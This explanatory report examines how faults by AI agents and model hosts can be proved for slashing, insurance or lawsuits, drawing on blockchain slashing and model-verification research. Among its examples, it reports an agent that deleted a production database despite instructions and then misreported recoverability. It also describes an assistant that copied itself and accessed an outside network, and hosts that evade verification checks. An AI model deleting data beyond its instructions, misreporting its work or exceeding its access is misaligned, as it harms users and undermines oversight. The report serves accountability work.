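# Which AI agent failures are attributable enough to be slashed, insured or litigated

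## What has to be shown before someone can be made to pay?

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act, for example by running commands, sending messages or making payments. Agents occasionally destroy data or send money to the wrong place, and three main mechanisms can shift the resulting loss to someone else. The company behind the agent can post a bond, money locked up in advance that it loses if someone shows that a specified fault occurred. An insurer can pay under a policy, or a court can order a person or company to pay damages. Each mechanism depends on different evidence, so a loss that is easy to recover through one may be practically impossible to recover through another.

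In a hypothetical case, a software company sells a bookkeeping agent for $100 a month. A wholesaler of kitchen equipment connects the agent to its database and asks it to clear out duplicate invoices. The agent runs a command that deletes the customer table, including every name, address and open order. The wholesaler spends $6,000 recovering the data and loses another $14,000 because it can't fill orders in the meantime. A café waiting for an oven opens two weeks late.

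In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's production database. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) reports that the agent had explicit instructions to change nothing, and that it afterwards falsely claimed the data was unrecoverable. Replit's chief executive promised the customer a refund. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) points out that this was goodwill, so nobody had to prove anything to get it.

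The wholesaler's case involves four parties. The model developer trained the language model inside the agent. The operator, here the software company, built and sells the agent. The wholesaler is the user. The café, which the agent harmed, is a third party. It has no contract with the operator and may never have heard of it.

The model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, passes its tool calls to other systems, such as the wholesaler's database, and handles the user's approvals. This makes the harness a convenient place to record the agent's tool calls, their inputs and results, and any approvals. That record is called the execution trace. For the wholesaler, it might show a delete command, the name of the table, the database's confirmation that the deletion succeeded, and no prior approval.

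### The facts in dispute

A claimant may have to show as many as five things: that the deletion happened, that it broke a rule, whose agent did it, that it caused the loss, and how large the loss was. The other side can contest each one.

The table is certainly gone, but an employee with the right password could have deleted it. The trace that would show who did may well be on the operator's servers, so the wholesaler would have to ask for evidence from the company it is claiming against. Cryptographic logging solves part of this problem. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for forensic records of agent systems, states that a tamper-evident log can prove that nobody altered the entries but not that they are complete. An operator whose harness failed to record the delete command could therefore hand over an unaltered log that doesn't show the deletion.

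Whether the deletion broke a rule depends a good deal on how the rule is worded. Hua and colleagues call a violation objective if a program can check it from the records, and subjective if it takes interpretation. A program can check a ban on sending money to one numbered account, but someone has to interpret a ban on sending money to people the user dislikes. "Delete no table without the user's approval" is objective only if the harness stores approvals as separate entries. If the wholesaler just typed "clean this up" in a chat, someone has to decide whether that permitted the deletion.

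The wholesaler knows whose agent it was because it gets a monthly invoice, but a stranger often doesn't know. According to *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), there is no reliable way to trace a harmful agent back to the operator that deployed it. Arbel and colleagues call tying each act to a responsible human "thin" identification, and they imagine a case where it fails. A householder lets an assistant speed up the home network. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself and consults other companies' models. Three months later, federal agents come to the house about unauthorised use of a defence contractor's network. By then some of the AI systems involved no longer exist, and nobody claims the one that approved the connection.

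In the strict sense, a fault is attributable only if there is evidence that identifies who committed it and that nobody could have produced against an innocent party. An invoice and an editable log do not meet this standard. A command cryptographically signed by the operator nearly meets it, provided the operator has kept its key safe.

Causation can be hard to prove. Suppose the wholesaler's nightly backup had been failing since spring. With a working backup, the wholesaler would have lost only an afternoon to the deletion, so the operator will argue that the wholesaler's neglect caused the rest of the loss. Asking the agent to explain its actions won't help much, because *HANSARD* treats an agent's account of its own reasons as something that needs explaining too, and the Replit agent was wrong even about whether the data could be recovered. As for the size of the loss, receipts document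 the 6,000 dollars spent on recovery, but the 14,000 dollars in lost business is an estimate.

*AUDITA* (2026) describes an auditing system for groups of autonomous agents and machines. The system reports each failure under the four headings of negligence law: duty, breach, causation and harm. The paper also warns that the parties will contest any log once liability depends on it.

### What each mechanism needs

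Slashing, a practice that comes from blockchains, automatically confiscates a bond once somebody submits proof of a fault. In the version Hua and colleagues built for agents, the operator deposits money with a program on a blockchain and registers a promise together with a fixed payout. A user who suspects a breach files a claim, a verifier checks the trace against the promise, and the program pays out if the agent broke it. The user does not have to show a loss, and the operator's intent does not matter.

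First-party insurance pays for the policyholder's own loss, and liability insurance pays what the policyholder owes to others. *Cyber Insurance*, a US Federal Trade Commission guide for businesses, lists data recovery and income lost to an interruption under first-party cover, and settlements, judgments and litigation costs under liability cover, which it calls third-party coverage. The wholesaler would claim on a first-party policy. It would have to show a loss and a trigger, the event the policy requires before the insurer pays, but often not who was to blame. The operator would claim on its liability policy only after somebody had made a claim against it, so liability cover needs much the same evidence as a lawsuit.

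A lawsuit requires the most facts, but less certainty about each. The plaintiff has to identify a defendant and show a breach or a defect, causation and damages. Under the jury instructions of the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, a party in a civil case has to persuade the jury only that its claim is "more probably true than not true".

| Fact | Slashing | First-party insurance | Lawsuit |
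|---|---|---|---|
| The event happened | Yes, from the agreed records | Yes, and it must match the trigger | Yes |
| It broke a rule | Yes, the rule in the promise | Often not | Yes, a breach or a defect |
| Whose agent did it | Yes, a bonded party | Often not | Yes, a named defendant |
| It caused the loss | No | Yes, the covered event did | Yes |
| Size of the loss | No, the payout is fixed | Yes | Yes |
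| How sure | Enough to pass a set check | As the policy requires | More likely than not |

If the operator had backed the promise about deletions with a bond paying 2,000 dollars, the wholesaler would collect that sum on the evidence of the trace, even if it had restored the table from a backup in five minutes. A first-party insurance policy with suitable wording could cover most of the 20,000 dollars without anyone establishing whether the agent, an employee or an intruder gave the command. The café has no claim on the bond, because Hua and colleagues' scheme pays only parties to the session whom the operator has registered as claimants. Unless the café has its own insurance, it would have to sue to recover its losses.

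Proving all five facts does not guarantee full payment either. Hua and colleagues note that OpenAI's and Anthropic's commercial terms of 2025 cap liability at twelve months of fees, with exceptions. If the bookkeeping contract had the same cap, the wholesaler would recover 1,200 dollars out of 20,000.

### How large a penalty has to be

Compensating a victim and punishing a wrongdoer call for different sums. Compensation starts from what the victim lost, while a punishment meant to deter starts from what the wrongdoer stood to gain and how likely it was to get away with it. An insurer that restores the wholesaler's data compensates the wholesaler without punishing anyone, unless it later raises a premium or seeks to recover the money from the operator. Slashing a bond punishes whoever posted it, even if the rules require the money to be destroyed rather than paid to the victim.

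The arithmetic of deterrence is short. Let G be what the operator gains from a fault, B the bond it stands to lose, and p the chance that someone detects and proves the fault. The bond deters only if

p × B ≥ G.

Suppose the operator saves $1,000 by skipping the approval step it promised, and someone catches such omissions one time in ten. A $10,000 bond is then just enough to cancel the gain, because the expected loss is 0.1 × $10,000 = $1,000. With a $5,000 bond, the operator expects to lose $500 and comes out $500 ahead on average.

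The bond needed to deter a fault depends on p, the chance of catching it, which varies widely between faults. *AgentCity* (2026), a proposal for governing economies of agents by blockchain, estimates that comparing digital fingerprints of the output catches a swapped output nearly every time but a subtle change of meaning almost never. It estimates that human reviewers would catch the change of meaning 70 to 90 percent of the time. If cheating gains 1,000 dollars, a 70 percent chance of detection requires a bond of about 1,430 dollars. With the fingerprint check alone, p is so close to zero that no practical bond would be large enough.

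Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in the dictionary entry *law, public enforcement of*, set the penalty by dividing the harm, rather than the gain, by p, the probability of having to pay. People then go ahead only when they gain more from an act than others lose. The rule also shows why ordinary damages can deter too little. If one victim in ten proves a claim, an operator whose fault causes a 20,000-dollar loss expects to pay 2,000 dollars on average. For that average to equal the full loss, the penalty would have to be 200,000 dollars, ten times the wholesaler's loss.

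Few small operators have 200,000 dollars. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026), on companies that sell legal help from AI, describes such firms as judgment-proof, meaning they cannot pay what a court could award and so disregard any liability beyond their assets. In the formula, B cannot exceed what the payer has to lose. A bond helps because the money has already been deposited. It can also be used to penalize the risky act itself. Polinsky and Shavell point out that a penalty for the act can be smaller than a penalty for the harm, since most risky acts cause no harm. If one omitted approval step in ten leads to a 20,000-dollar deletion, the expected harm of an omission is 2,000 dollars. With certain detection, charging 2,000 dollars per omission deters as much as a 20,000-dollar judgment after each deletion.

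Wrongful convictions increase the bond required. If an honest operator faces a chance q of being wrongly convicted, it expects to lose q × B, so the condition becomes (p − q) × B ≥ G. With q at 0.02, the bond in the example has to rise from 10,000 to 12,500 dollars, and an honest operator expects to lose 250 dollars. Once q reaches p, a bond of any size is useless. Polinsky and Shavell add that wrongful convictions drive people out of worthwhile activities.

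In tests on three benchmarks, the checker that Hua and colleagues built found a violation in 63.6 percent of the runs that contained one, with a false-positive rate of 6.7 percent. If every user filed a claim after every session, a payout of about 1,760 dollars would be needed to offset an operator's gain of 1,000 dollars from a violation. A blameless operator would then expect to lose about 118 dollars a session, while the wholesaler pays only 100 a month. That loss is a rough upper bound, because users must post a small bond that they lose if the claim fails and so would not claim every time, but it is still a lot to ask of an honest company.

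The value of q also depends on who keeps the records. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) describes a simulated town in which ten agents belonged to three organisations. One organisation held the only log and judged every complaint. When the researchers scripted that organisation to cheat, it upheld all 55 of its own false reports against innocent agents and none of the 42 complaints about its own agents. The same false reports all failed when every organisation checked the record for itself. This result is more of an illustration than a discovery, because the researchers wrote the rules that produced it and two of them designed the record-keeping protocol.

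### Who feels the penalty

The operator does these sums, and nobody should count on the model to do them. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) observes that bonuses and fines work on human agents through self-interest, which AI agents arguably lack, and quotes legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey as saying that robots "don't necessarily care about money". Making agents care about money could backfire, because an agent that guarded its own funds would have a conflict of interest with its user. Kolt also thinks the problem is often competence rather than motivation. That fits the bookkeeping agent, which had nothing to gain from deleting the table.

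*Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 language models on eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers and transcribing distorted text. Promising the models money for correct answers had no detectable effect. This result isn't decisive, because no real payment backed the promise and the models already averaged 90 percent or more on four of the tasks without it.

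Hyland-Wood and colleagues tested actual penalties in their simulated town. After 49 of 57 sanctions, the sanctioned agent offended again, typically within one simulated hour. However, 54 of the sanctions went to one agent whose profile told it to stir up conflict, and all the agents ran on Grok models, so the result is weak evidence about agents in general. The other agents may have responded to enforcement. In an earlier round, they committed 39 crimes with no enforcement, 18 when witnesses could report them and 9 when signed records made proof certain. With five runs per condition, this is only tentative evidence. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for legal infrastructure for agents, says it is unknown whether disapproval from other agents changes an agent's later conduct.

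Arbel and colleagues take the opposite view from Kolt. They argue that an agent pursuing a goal already works around obstacles, and that a sanction taking away money or computing power it needs is one more obstacle. For such sanctions to work, the law would need "thick" identification, which means sorting AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals, so that the sanction hits the one that misbehaved. They propose a company that AIs run and humans own, with assets that a court can take.

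The argument may well hold for an agent that has assets and expects to keep operating, but the bookkeeping agent has no bank account. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) adds that a sanctioned agent could copy itself and get new credentials, much as a failed firm reopens under a new name. Even Xu, who wants agents to hold their own wallets and stake their reputations, says in *The Agent Economy* (2026) that no one can meaningfully fine or imprison a machine.

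A fine can affect a model indirectly. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) translates fines into negative rewards for agents that learn, and into restrictions on what language-model agents may do. The bookkeeping agent's developer or operator would have to impose these, so a fine has to cost a company money before it changes the software. Polinsky and Shavell reach a similar conclusion about human employees and contractors. If a fine falls on an agent who cannot pay it in full, they argue, the agent and principal together escape part of the penalty, so the law should make the principal pay the rest. By that reasoning, the principal of an agent that owns nothing should pay the whole fine.

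## Which faults do blockchains punish automatically, and which can they not prove?

The biggest working example of slashing is on the blockchain Ethereum. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep together without a central bookkeeper, so they must agree on which batch of transactions, or block, comes next. On Ethereum, validators do this by proposing blocks and voting on them. Anyone can run a validator by locking up at least 32 ether (ETH, Ethereum's currency) as a bond, known as stake. Validators earn a yield for this work, and they lose some or all of their stake if somebody proves that they broke certain rules. At the end of September 2026 they had 43.8 million ETH locked up, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum Validators Hold Record 43.8 Million Ether as Yield Falls* (2026).

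No court takes part, and nobody needs to know who owns a validator. The trade-off is that the rules cover only a very narrow set of faults.

### Two votes that contradict each other

A validator signs its votes with a secret key, and anyone can check the signatures with its public key. It votes once per epoch, which lasts about six and a half minutes. Each vote names the block that the validator treats as the latest. It also links a source checkpoint in the ledger, which the validator accepts as settled, to a target checkpoint, which it is voting to settle next.

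Suppose a validator signs two votes for the target of epoch 500, one for checkpoint A and one for checkpoint B. The rules allow one vote per epoch, so anyone who holds both votes can prove the fault by presenting them together. The proof doesn't depend on when the validator sent the votes, who received them or why it signed twice. *Incentives in Ethereum's Hybrid Casper Protocol* (2019) describes an early version of the design in which a report could succeed even on a copy of the chain that contained neither vote, because the signatures were enough evidence.

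The wholesaler's dispute required proof of five facts. Two conflicting votes prove three of them: what happened, that it broke a rule, and which bonded key did it. The blockchain can punish the fault without proof of the other two, causation and the size of the loss.

Ethereum has three slashable offences:

- **Double proposal.** A validator signs two different blocks for the same slot, the twelve-second turn in which one validator may propose.
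- **Double vote.** It signs two different votes with the same target epoch. Two votes that agree on the checkpoints but name different latest blocks count as well.
- **Surround vote.** It signs one vote whose source and target enclose those of another, for example a vote from epoch 10 to epoch 14 and a vote from 11 to 13.

A program can test a pair of votes by comparing a few numbers (the code is in *Part 3* of eth2book, Ben Edgington's online handbook to Ethereum). *Combining GHOST and Casper* (2020), which sets out the design behind Ethereum's voting, proves that a validator following the protocol never commits these offences by accident. The protocol requires exactly one vote per epoch, so the validator never has a reason to sign a second vote.

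### What a slashed validator pays

The validator immediately loses 1/4096 of its balance, which is 0.0078 ETH on a stake of 32. That figure comes from Ethereum's *Electra*, the official specification for part of the Pectra upgrade of 2025. The validator then has to leave, but it can't take its money out for 36 days, and in that time it pays the ordinary penalties for missing votes. The staking company Figment puts these at about 0.05 ETH in *Beyond the Basics*. On day 18 comes a correlation penalty:

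penalty = balance × min(3 × slashed stake, total stake) / total stake

Slashed stake here means the combined stake of all validators slashed in the 18 days before and the 18 days after a given validator's slashing. If only one validator with 32 ETH is slashed in that period and total stake is 43,800,000 ETH, the penalty is 32 × (3 × 32) / 43,800,000, or about 0.00007 ETH. If validators with a third of all stake are slashed together, 3 × slashed stake equals the total stake, so each of them loses its entire stake.

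| Stake slashed within the window | Correlation penalty on 32 ETH |
|---|---|
| One validator (32 ETH) | 0.00007 ETH |
| 1% of all stake | 0.96 ETH |
| 10% of all stake | 9.6 ETH |
| One third or more | 32 ETH |

The lone offender therefore loses roughly 0.06 ETH in all, less than 0.2 percent of its stake, mostly for being absent afterwards. One validator that votes twice can do hardly any damage, while an attack that reverses settled transactions needs a third of the network's total stake. Since a program can't detect intent directly, the number of simultaneous offences serves as a rough substitute for evidence of it.

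Before Pectra, the immediate penalty was 1/32 of the balance, or 1 ETH for an ordinary validator. Pectra also raised the maximum balance of a single validator to 2,048 ETH, so under the old rule a validator of that size would have lost 64 ETH for one fault. According to the staking company Kiln, the new rules were also meant to penalize operators less for errors that don't threaten the network. The next upgrade, Glamsterdam, still had no date for the main network in late November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum’s Glamsterdam Upgrade Set for Dec. 15 Hoodi Testnet Activation* (2026).

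### Accountable safety

Researchers want a blockchain to have both safety and liveness. Safety means that no two honest participants ever end up with conflicting final ledgers. Liveness means that every valid transaction is eventually added to the ledger.

*Commitment Attacks on Ethereum's Reward Mechanism* (2024) says a protocol has accountable safety with resilience f if, whenever safety is violated, a cryptographic proof identifies at least f validators who broke the protocol and no honest ones, except with negligible probability. The exception covers events such as somebody guessing a secret key.

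The guarantee follows from counting votes. Ethereum finalises a checkpoint only when validators with two thirds of the stake vote for it. Suppose there are 300 validators with equal stakes, and two conflicting checkpoints for the same epoch each collect 200 votes. That makes 400 votes from 300 validators, so at least 100 of them must have signed both. Their signatures are on record, so each of them can be slashed. If the checkpoints belong to different epochs, the surround rule gives the same result. *Accountable Liveness* (Lewis-Pye, Neu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a well-designed protocol can produce such proofs even if all but two of the participants are attackers.

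### Why silence is different

A validator that sends nothing leaves no signature to compare with another. An outsider can't distinguish it from a validator whose messages were lost. Attackers can use this to stall a chain or keep particular transactions out of it.

When Ethereum stops finalising blocks, a rule called the inactivity leak drains the stake of validators who aren't voting. *Babylon* (Tas, Yu and colleagues, 2022) describes how this could also penalise honest validators. The attackers stop communicating with everyone else and build a second version of the chain in private. The honest validators don't know it exists, so they appear absent and lose stake there, while the attackers appear absent and lose stake on the public chain. Much later, the attackers publish their version. Anyone who was online throughout knows which chain was secret, but a newcomer sees two chains with opposite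 groups missing and can't tell which group was honest.

Suppose a procedure collects everyone's records after a stall and produces a proof of guilt that would convince a newcomer. In the case above, it has to blame somebody. But the records could look exactly the same if the people it blames were honest and the others had hidden the chain, and a newcomer who wasn't there during the stall couldn't tell the difference. A procedure that never convicts the innocent can therefore blame nobody. Tas and colleagues prove that no proof-of-stake protocol can guarantee even one provable culprit after a liveness failure while also staying safe against even one attacker, unless it relies on some outside source of trust. The theorem holds even when every message between honest participants arrives within a known time.

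The proposed remedy uses a separate chain, maintained by Bitcoin miners, as an outside clock. If someone complains that the main chain has stalled, validators must post their next round of votes on the miners' chain. Those whose votes don't appear there within a set number of blocks lose their stake. Anyone can check which validators missed the deadline, but the scheme requires trusting the miners.

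Lewis-Pye and colleagues show that a protocol can identify attackers without an outside clock, on two conditions. Attackers must make up less than half of the participants, and the network must be unreliable less than half of the time over any sufficiently long stretch. The protocol runs in rounds, and a participant who sees no progress in a round names the others it blames. When the network is working, honest participants never blame each other, and because they are the majority, no honest participant is blamed by a majority. So if the network worked in most rounds, anyone a majority blamed in most rounds must be an attacker. This test can miss attackers, so the full rule first discards rounds in which the blame overlaps too little with the blame in other rounds.

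The honest majority breaks the newcomer's tie, because the newcomer can now count the participants on each side. Lewis-Pye and colleagues also prove that both conditions are necessary for protocols with the usual tolerance of attackers. The protocol can identify fewer culprits as the number of attackers grows and the network fails more often. By their formula, with 300 participants, at most 120 attackers and a network that fails up to a fifth of the time, it can identify about 90. With 149 attackers and a network that fails almost half the time, it can identify about two. These numbers matter only when attackers make up more than a third of participants, since a smaller group can't stall the chain.

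An older system treats the two kinds of evidence separately. In 2007 Andreas Haeberlen, Petr Kouznetsov and Peter Druschel presented PeerReview, in which every computer on a network keeps a log of its messages and signs commitments to it, so it can't rewrite the log later without detection. Other computers act as witnesses, fetching the log and replaying it against a correct copy of the software. If the log contradicts itself or the software, the witnesses have evidence that anyone can check, and they expose the computer. If the computer doesn't answer, they can only suspect it until it does. PeerReview never exposes a correct computer, though it may well suspect one for a while, but never permanently. Temporary suspicion is harmless as long as no money depends on it.

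Some networks do take stake from validators for inactivity. In *Aztec's New Slashing Design*, block proposers vote to take a set share of the stake of any validator that has been inactive for too long. They judge by attendance, so their vote doesn't distinguish a validator that refused to work from one whose internet connection failed. An operator who joins such a network accepts the risk of losing stake in either case.

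### Faults that people can agree on

EigenLayer lets people who have staked ETH on Ethereum pledge the same ETH as a bond for other services, such as a price feed. Many of those services can fail in ways that no program can check. For example, a price feed that reports bitcoin at one dollar has broken no signature rule, but anyone who follows the market can see that it is wrong.

EigenLayer's developers distinguish objective faults, which a program can establish from the evidence, from "intersubjective" faults, which no program can check but on which any reasonable observers would agree. In their 2024 white paper, they propose to punish intersubjective faults by splitting a token called EIGEN. A challenger who believes that stakers cheated puts up money and creates a new version of the token in which the accused have lost their holdings. Users and exchanges then decide which version to treat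 as real. If they side with the challenger, the old version loses its value and the accused lose their stake.

The plan adapts an existing last resort for punishing censorship. a16z crypto's *The cryptoeconomics of slashing* explains that no algorithm can prove a validator is censoring transactions, so the community would have to agree on a new version of the whole chain in which the censors lose their stake. Splitting one token would be far less disruptive than splitting Ethereum, but it still depends on many people looking at the same facts. Anyone can look up the price of bitcoin, but the wholesaler's deleted customer table isn't public, and few strangers would study a private company's execution trace to decide who should lose a bond.

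### Burning the bond or paying it out

A slashed bond does not necessarily compensate the victim. Ethereum destroys, or burns, the money apart from a reward for reporting, according to eth2book's *Slashing*. Polkadot, another proof-of-stake network, has put slashed funds into a common pool since March 2026, according to Polkadot's *Offenses and Slashes*. *STAKESURE* (2024) assumes burning when it calculates the cost of an attack, but also proposes using slashed stake to compensate users who have bought insurance.

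Burning the bond doesn't compensate the victim, but it prevents anyone from profiting from a conviction. If the bond went to whoever claimed to be harmed, an attacker could pose as its own victim and collect its own penalty. Rewarding the reporter creates the same problem on a smaller scale. The 2019 design gave the reporter 4 percent of the offender's deposit, while Ethereum now gives 1/4096. Rated's *Slashing on Ethereum* explains that a larger reward would encourage false reports and spam. Since Pectra, the reward equals the immediate penalty, so that money goes from the offender to the validator that includes the evidence in a block, rather than being burned.

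### Who has been slashed, and why

*Ethereum Proof-of-Stake Consensus Layer* (2023) counted 248 slashings up to May 2023, 230 for votes and 18 for proposals. By June 2026 the total had reached 573 validators in 151 events, according to Rated's *Slashings*. That is a tiny share of the well over a million validators that have made deposits. The slashings are also clustered, because an operator often runs thousands of validators and one mistake can hit many of them. Kraken, Bitcoin Suisse and Ankr account for 257 of the 573.

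Nearly all known slashings look like accidents. As far as Edgington could determine, every slashing but one happened because an operator ran the same validator key on two machines, perhaps to keep voting if one failed, and the machines cast different votes. In the exception, a proposer attacked a relay, a service that passes blocks from the firms that assemble them to the validators that propose them. Consensys' *Understanding Slashing in Ethereum Staking* attributes all 414 slashings up to February 2024 to operational errors, as far as the company knows, which overlooks the relay attack. Consensys runs validators, so it has some interest in calling slashings accidental, but later cases fit the pattern. In September 2025, 39 validators lost stake in one incident. Cryptonewz (2025) reported that routine maintenance at Ankr had set off one group of slashings, and that investigators suspected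 a duplicate setup in another case.

It is less certain that all rule-breakers get caught. He and Li (2022), in *Contract Enforcement and Decentralized Consensus*, reported that more than 75 percent of offences on Ethereum had escaped slashing. If so, the chance of conviction would be below one in four, and by the deterrence formula a bond would have to be more than four times the gain. However, He and Li left open whether their figure reflected a flaw in Ethereum or faulty data. A critic replied online that they and others couldn't verify the claim, and disputed one of the paper's examples in detail. In the 2023 count, 81 percent of the slashed offences came to light within ten slots, about two minutes, but this leaves out any that nobody noticed.

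### The dispute over slashing

eth2book argues that the immediate slashing penalty, then 1 ETH, had only ever punished small stakers for setting up their machines badly, and that Ethereum should drop it. The Pectra upgrade later cut the penalty to 1/128 of its former size.

a16z crypto, the blockchain arm of a venture capital firm, makes the case for keeping slashing. Sreeram Kannan, who founded EigenLayer, wrote the article with Soubhik Deb, so it isn't a neutral source, but the argument stands on its own. Opponents say that an attack would ruin the value of the currency and that this is deterrent enough. Kannan and Deb reply with a bribe. An attacker promises each validator slightly more than its normal reward if the attack fails, and a token sum if it succeeds. If the attack succeeds, the currency collapses whether or not a given validator took part, so it might as well take the money.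 If the attack fails, the validator still comes out ahead. Everyone accepts, the attack succeeds, and the briber owes next to nothing. With slashing, a validator that takes the bribe forfeits its own stake, so the briber has to cover the stake of a third of the network. At the level of September 2026, that is about 14.6 million ETH.

That calculation assumes that somebody carries out the slashing. *Too Late to Slash* (Chung and Liu-Zhang, 2026) drops this assumption. A penalty on a blockchain is a transaction, and the validators decide which transactions to include. In the paper's scheme, validators who are willing to attack first register in a public program. Registering breaks no rule, since nobody has signed two conflicting blocks yet. If too few have registered by the deadline, they all return to normal validation and lose nothing. If enough have registered to control the chain, they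 sign the conflicting blocks, keep out every transaction that would slash them, and withdraw their stake. Joining is therefore profitable if the attack yields any gain, even one much smaller than the stake.

Obvious countermeasures don't help much. If the network rewards informers, the conspirators can each post a deposit larger than what they could earn by betraying the rest. If it makes registration an offence, they can register through anonymous accounts, and any penalty the network imposes might then fall on an honest validator.

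Chung and Liu-Zhang describe their construction as idealised. It needs a larger coalition than an attack on safety alone would, and it ignores the fall in the currency's price. They accept that slashing may still help against carelessness, and that a community or a court outside the chain could still punish the attackers. Their objection applies to an operator's bond only if the operator has a say in whether the bond is forfeited. In Hyland-Wood and colleagues' simulated town, the organisation that kept the log and judged the complaints had that power.

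### Acts and omissions by agents

An AI agent whose harness signs every command can commit the same kind of fault as a double vote. Suppose the wholesaler's operator runs two copies of a payment agent, one as a backup, and both pay the same invoice. The two signed payments prove the fault without testimony. But nobody meant harm, and taking as much from this operator's bond as from a thief's would draw the same complaint as Ethereum's old penalty.

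Omissions are harder to prove. If the agent should have warned the wholesaler that its backups were failing and didn't, there is no record of the failure to produce. The operator can say that the warning was lost in transit or that the wholesaler deleted it. Even a missing approval is difficult to prove from a log that may be incomplete.

Careful wording can turn some omissions into acts. If every delete command must contain the user's signed approval, a signed command without one is enough to prove a breach. If the agent must file a backup receipt with an independent server by noon each day, a missing receipt is a missed deadline, much like a missing vote on the Bitcoin miners' chain. Both sides then have to trust the server, and the operator has to accept that it will sometimes pay for a network failure. But this works only for duties that someone thought of in advance. An agent that fails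 to notice a forged invoice may have followed every written rule, and its signed payment looks just like a correct one.

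## Can a company be caught running a different model from the one it promised?

The operator of the bookkeeping agent probably pays a hosting company for each request, and the company promises to run a particular language model. If the company secretly runs a cheaper one, that is the AI fault most similar to a double vote on Ethereum, because anyone with the promised model and the same input can repeat the work and compare the results.

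*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual ways to cheat. The host can replace a large model with a smaller one from the same family, or quantize the promised model, which means storing its numbers less precisely to save memory and computing time. Either trick is harder to spot if the host uses it on only some requests.

A mismatch can also be accidental. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug in Anthropic's service that went unnoticed for weeks. The bug kept the software from choosing the most likely words and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English prompts.

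### Why two honest runs can disagree

Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits might add 1,000, 4 and 4. From left to right, 1,000 + 4 is 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If the machine adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

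A language model computes huge numbers of such sums for every token (a word or piece of a word). The order of the additions depends on the type of chip, the software and how many other requests are in the same batch. The resulting differences are tiny, but the model picks each token by comparing scores, so when two tokens are nearly tied, they can change which one the model picks. The rest of the text then continues from a different token.

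Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which one model was run on the same prompt 1,000 times and produced 80 different outputs, even though it always took the top-scoring token. When Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to commercial services and to their own copies of two models, the outputs never matched exactly. A mismatch therefore doesn't prove by itself that a company switched models, and an auditor has to remove the ordinary variation or measure it.

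### Making honest runs identical

*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that removes the variation between runs. It runs on EigenLayer, whose founder, Sreeram Kannan, is a co-author. Each request fixes the chip type, software versions and random seed, and the software always adds numbers in the same order. The host signs a receipt for the request and the output, and publishes both in encrypted form. Anyone can challenge the result for a set period. If someone does, a committee of verifiers repeats the run inside secure hardware and votes on whether the output matches byte for byte. The host loses stake unless at least two thirds vote that it matches.

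EigenCloud's *Deterministic Inference Is Here*, the project's own announcement, puts the extra delay at about 1.8 percent. But the proof is weaker than a pair of conflicting signatures, because a little over a third of the committee could convict an honest host by voting falsely. The design therefore has to assume that at least two thirds of the verifiers, weighted by stake, are honest.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that works with a much weaker referee. The customer gives the same job to two hosts. If their answers differ, each host sends the referee a list of hashes, which are short digital fingerprints of each operation's inputs and outputs. The referee finds the first place where the lists differ. The hosts agree on everything before it, including the inputs to the disputed operation, so the referee only has to repeat that one operation to see which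 host got it wrong. This takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

The method needs identical results on different chips, so the researchers wrote a software library that fixes the order of additions. The library roughly doubled the running time of a model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and the customer also has to pay a second host. An honest host always wins the dispute, but if both hosts secretly run the same cheap model, their answers agree and no dispute begins. It is also hard to use an Ethereum program as the referee, because Ethereum has no built-in support for this kind of arithmetic.

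### Measuring the noise

Other methods allow for small differences between honest runs and test whether a given difference is too large. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the host saves a fingerprint of the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes to produce each token. Every 32 tokens, the host records the 128 largest values in the last layer and compresses them into 258 bytes. A verifier later runs the finished text through the promised model and counts how many of the 128 values have a different exponent, the power of two that sets a value's scale.

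Runs that used the promised model and prompt on different chips and software differed in at most 28 of the 128 values compared. Secretly changing the prompt altered at least 67 values, and using a different model altered at least 125. With the threshold set at 38 differing values, the method made no errors in these tests. Creating a fingerprint took 0.26 milliseconds per token.

The method can't reliably tell 8-bit arithmetic from the more precise 16-bit kind unless the verifier uses the same hardware and software as the host. A host could also write the text with a small model, then run the large one over the finished text to get valid fingerprints. It would still have to run the large model, but Karvonen and colleagues note that reading a text is often three to five times faster than writing it. More seriously for slashing, Ong and colleagues warn that customers might search for prompts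 that make an honest host fail the check. If the host's bond were paid to customers, they could do this regularly for profit.

Karvonen and colleagues also check how the host chose each token. Models usually choose partly at random, by adding a random number to each token's score and taking the highest total. A verifier who knows the random seed can add the same numbers. Suppose the verifier's totals are 7.31 for "invoice" and 7.30 for "bill", and the host wrote "bill". Rounding could explain a gap of 0.01, but hardly a gap of 3. The method averages these gaps over many tokens.

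The researchers tested this method on a 30-billion-parameter model, using several kinds of honest setup as the baseline. With 1,000 tokens, it separated a 4-bit version from honest runs almost perfectly at a false-alarm rate below 1 percent. It needed about 10,000 tokens to be as reliable when only the model's working memory was compressed, to 8 bits. The default score never detected a small change in temperature, the setting that controls how random the choices are, but other ways of combining the gaps worked better on a similarly subtle fault.

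They also audited five public services offering Llama 3.1 8B, a model whose weights anyone can download. Two gave results consistent with what they advertised, and the other three diverged further. Two of those three used an older template for formatting conversations, which probably explains much of the difference. A high score therefore shows that the host's setup differs from the auditor's. Whether that breaks a promise depends on the contract, which may name the model without mentioning its precision or template.

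### When the customer sees only text

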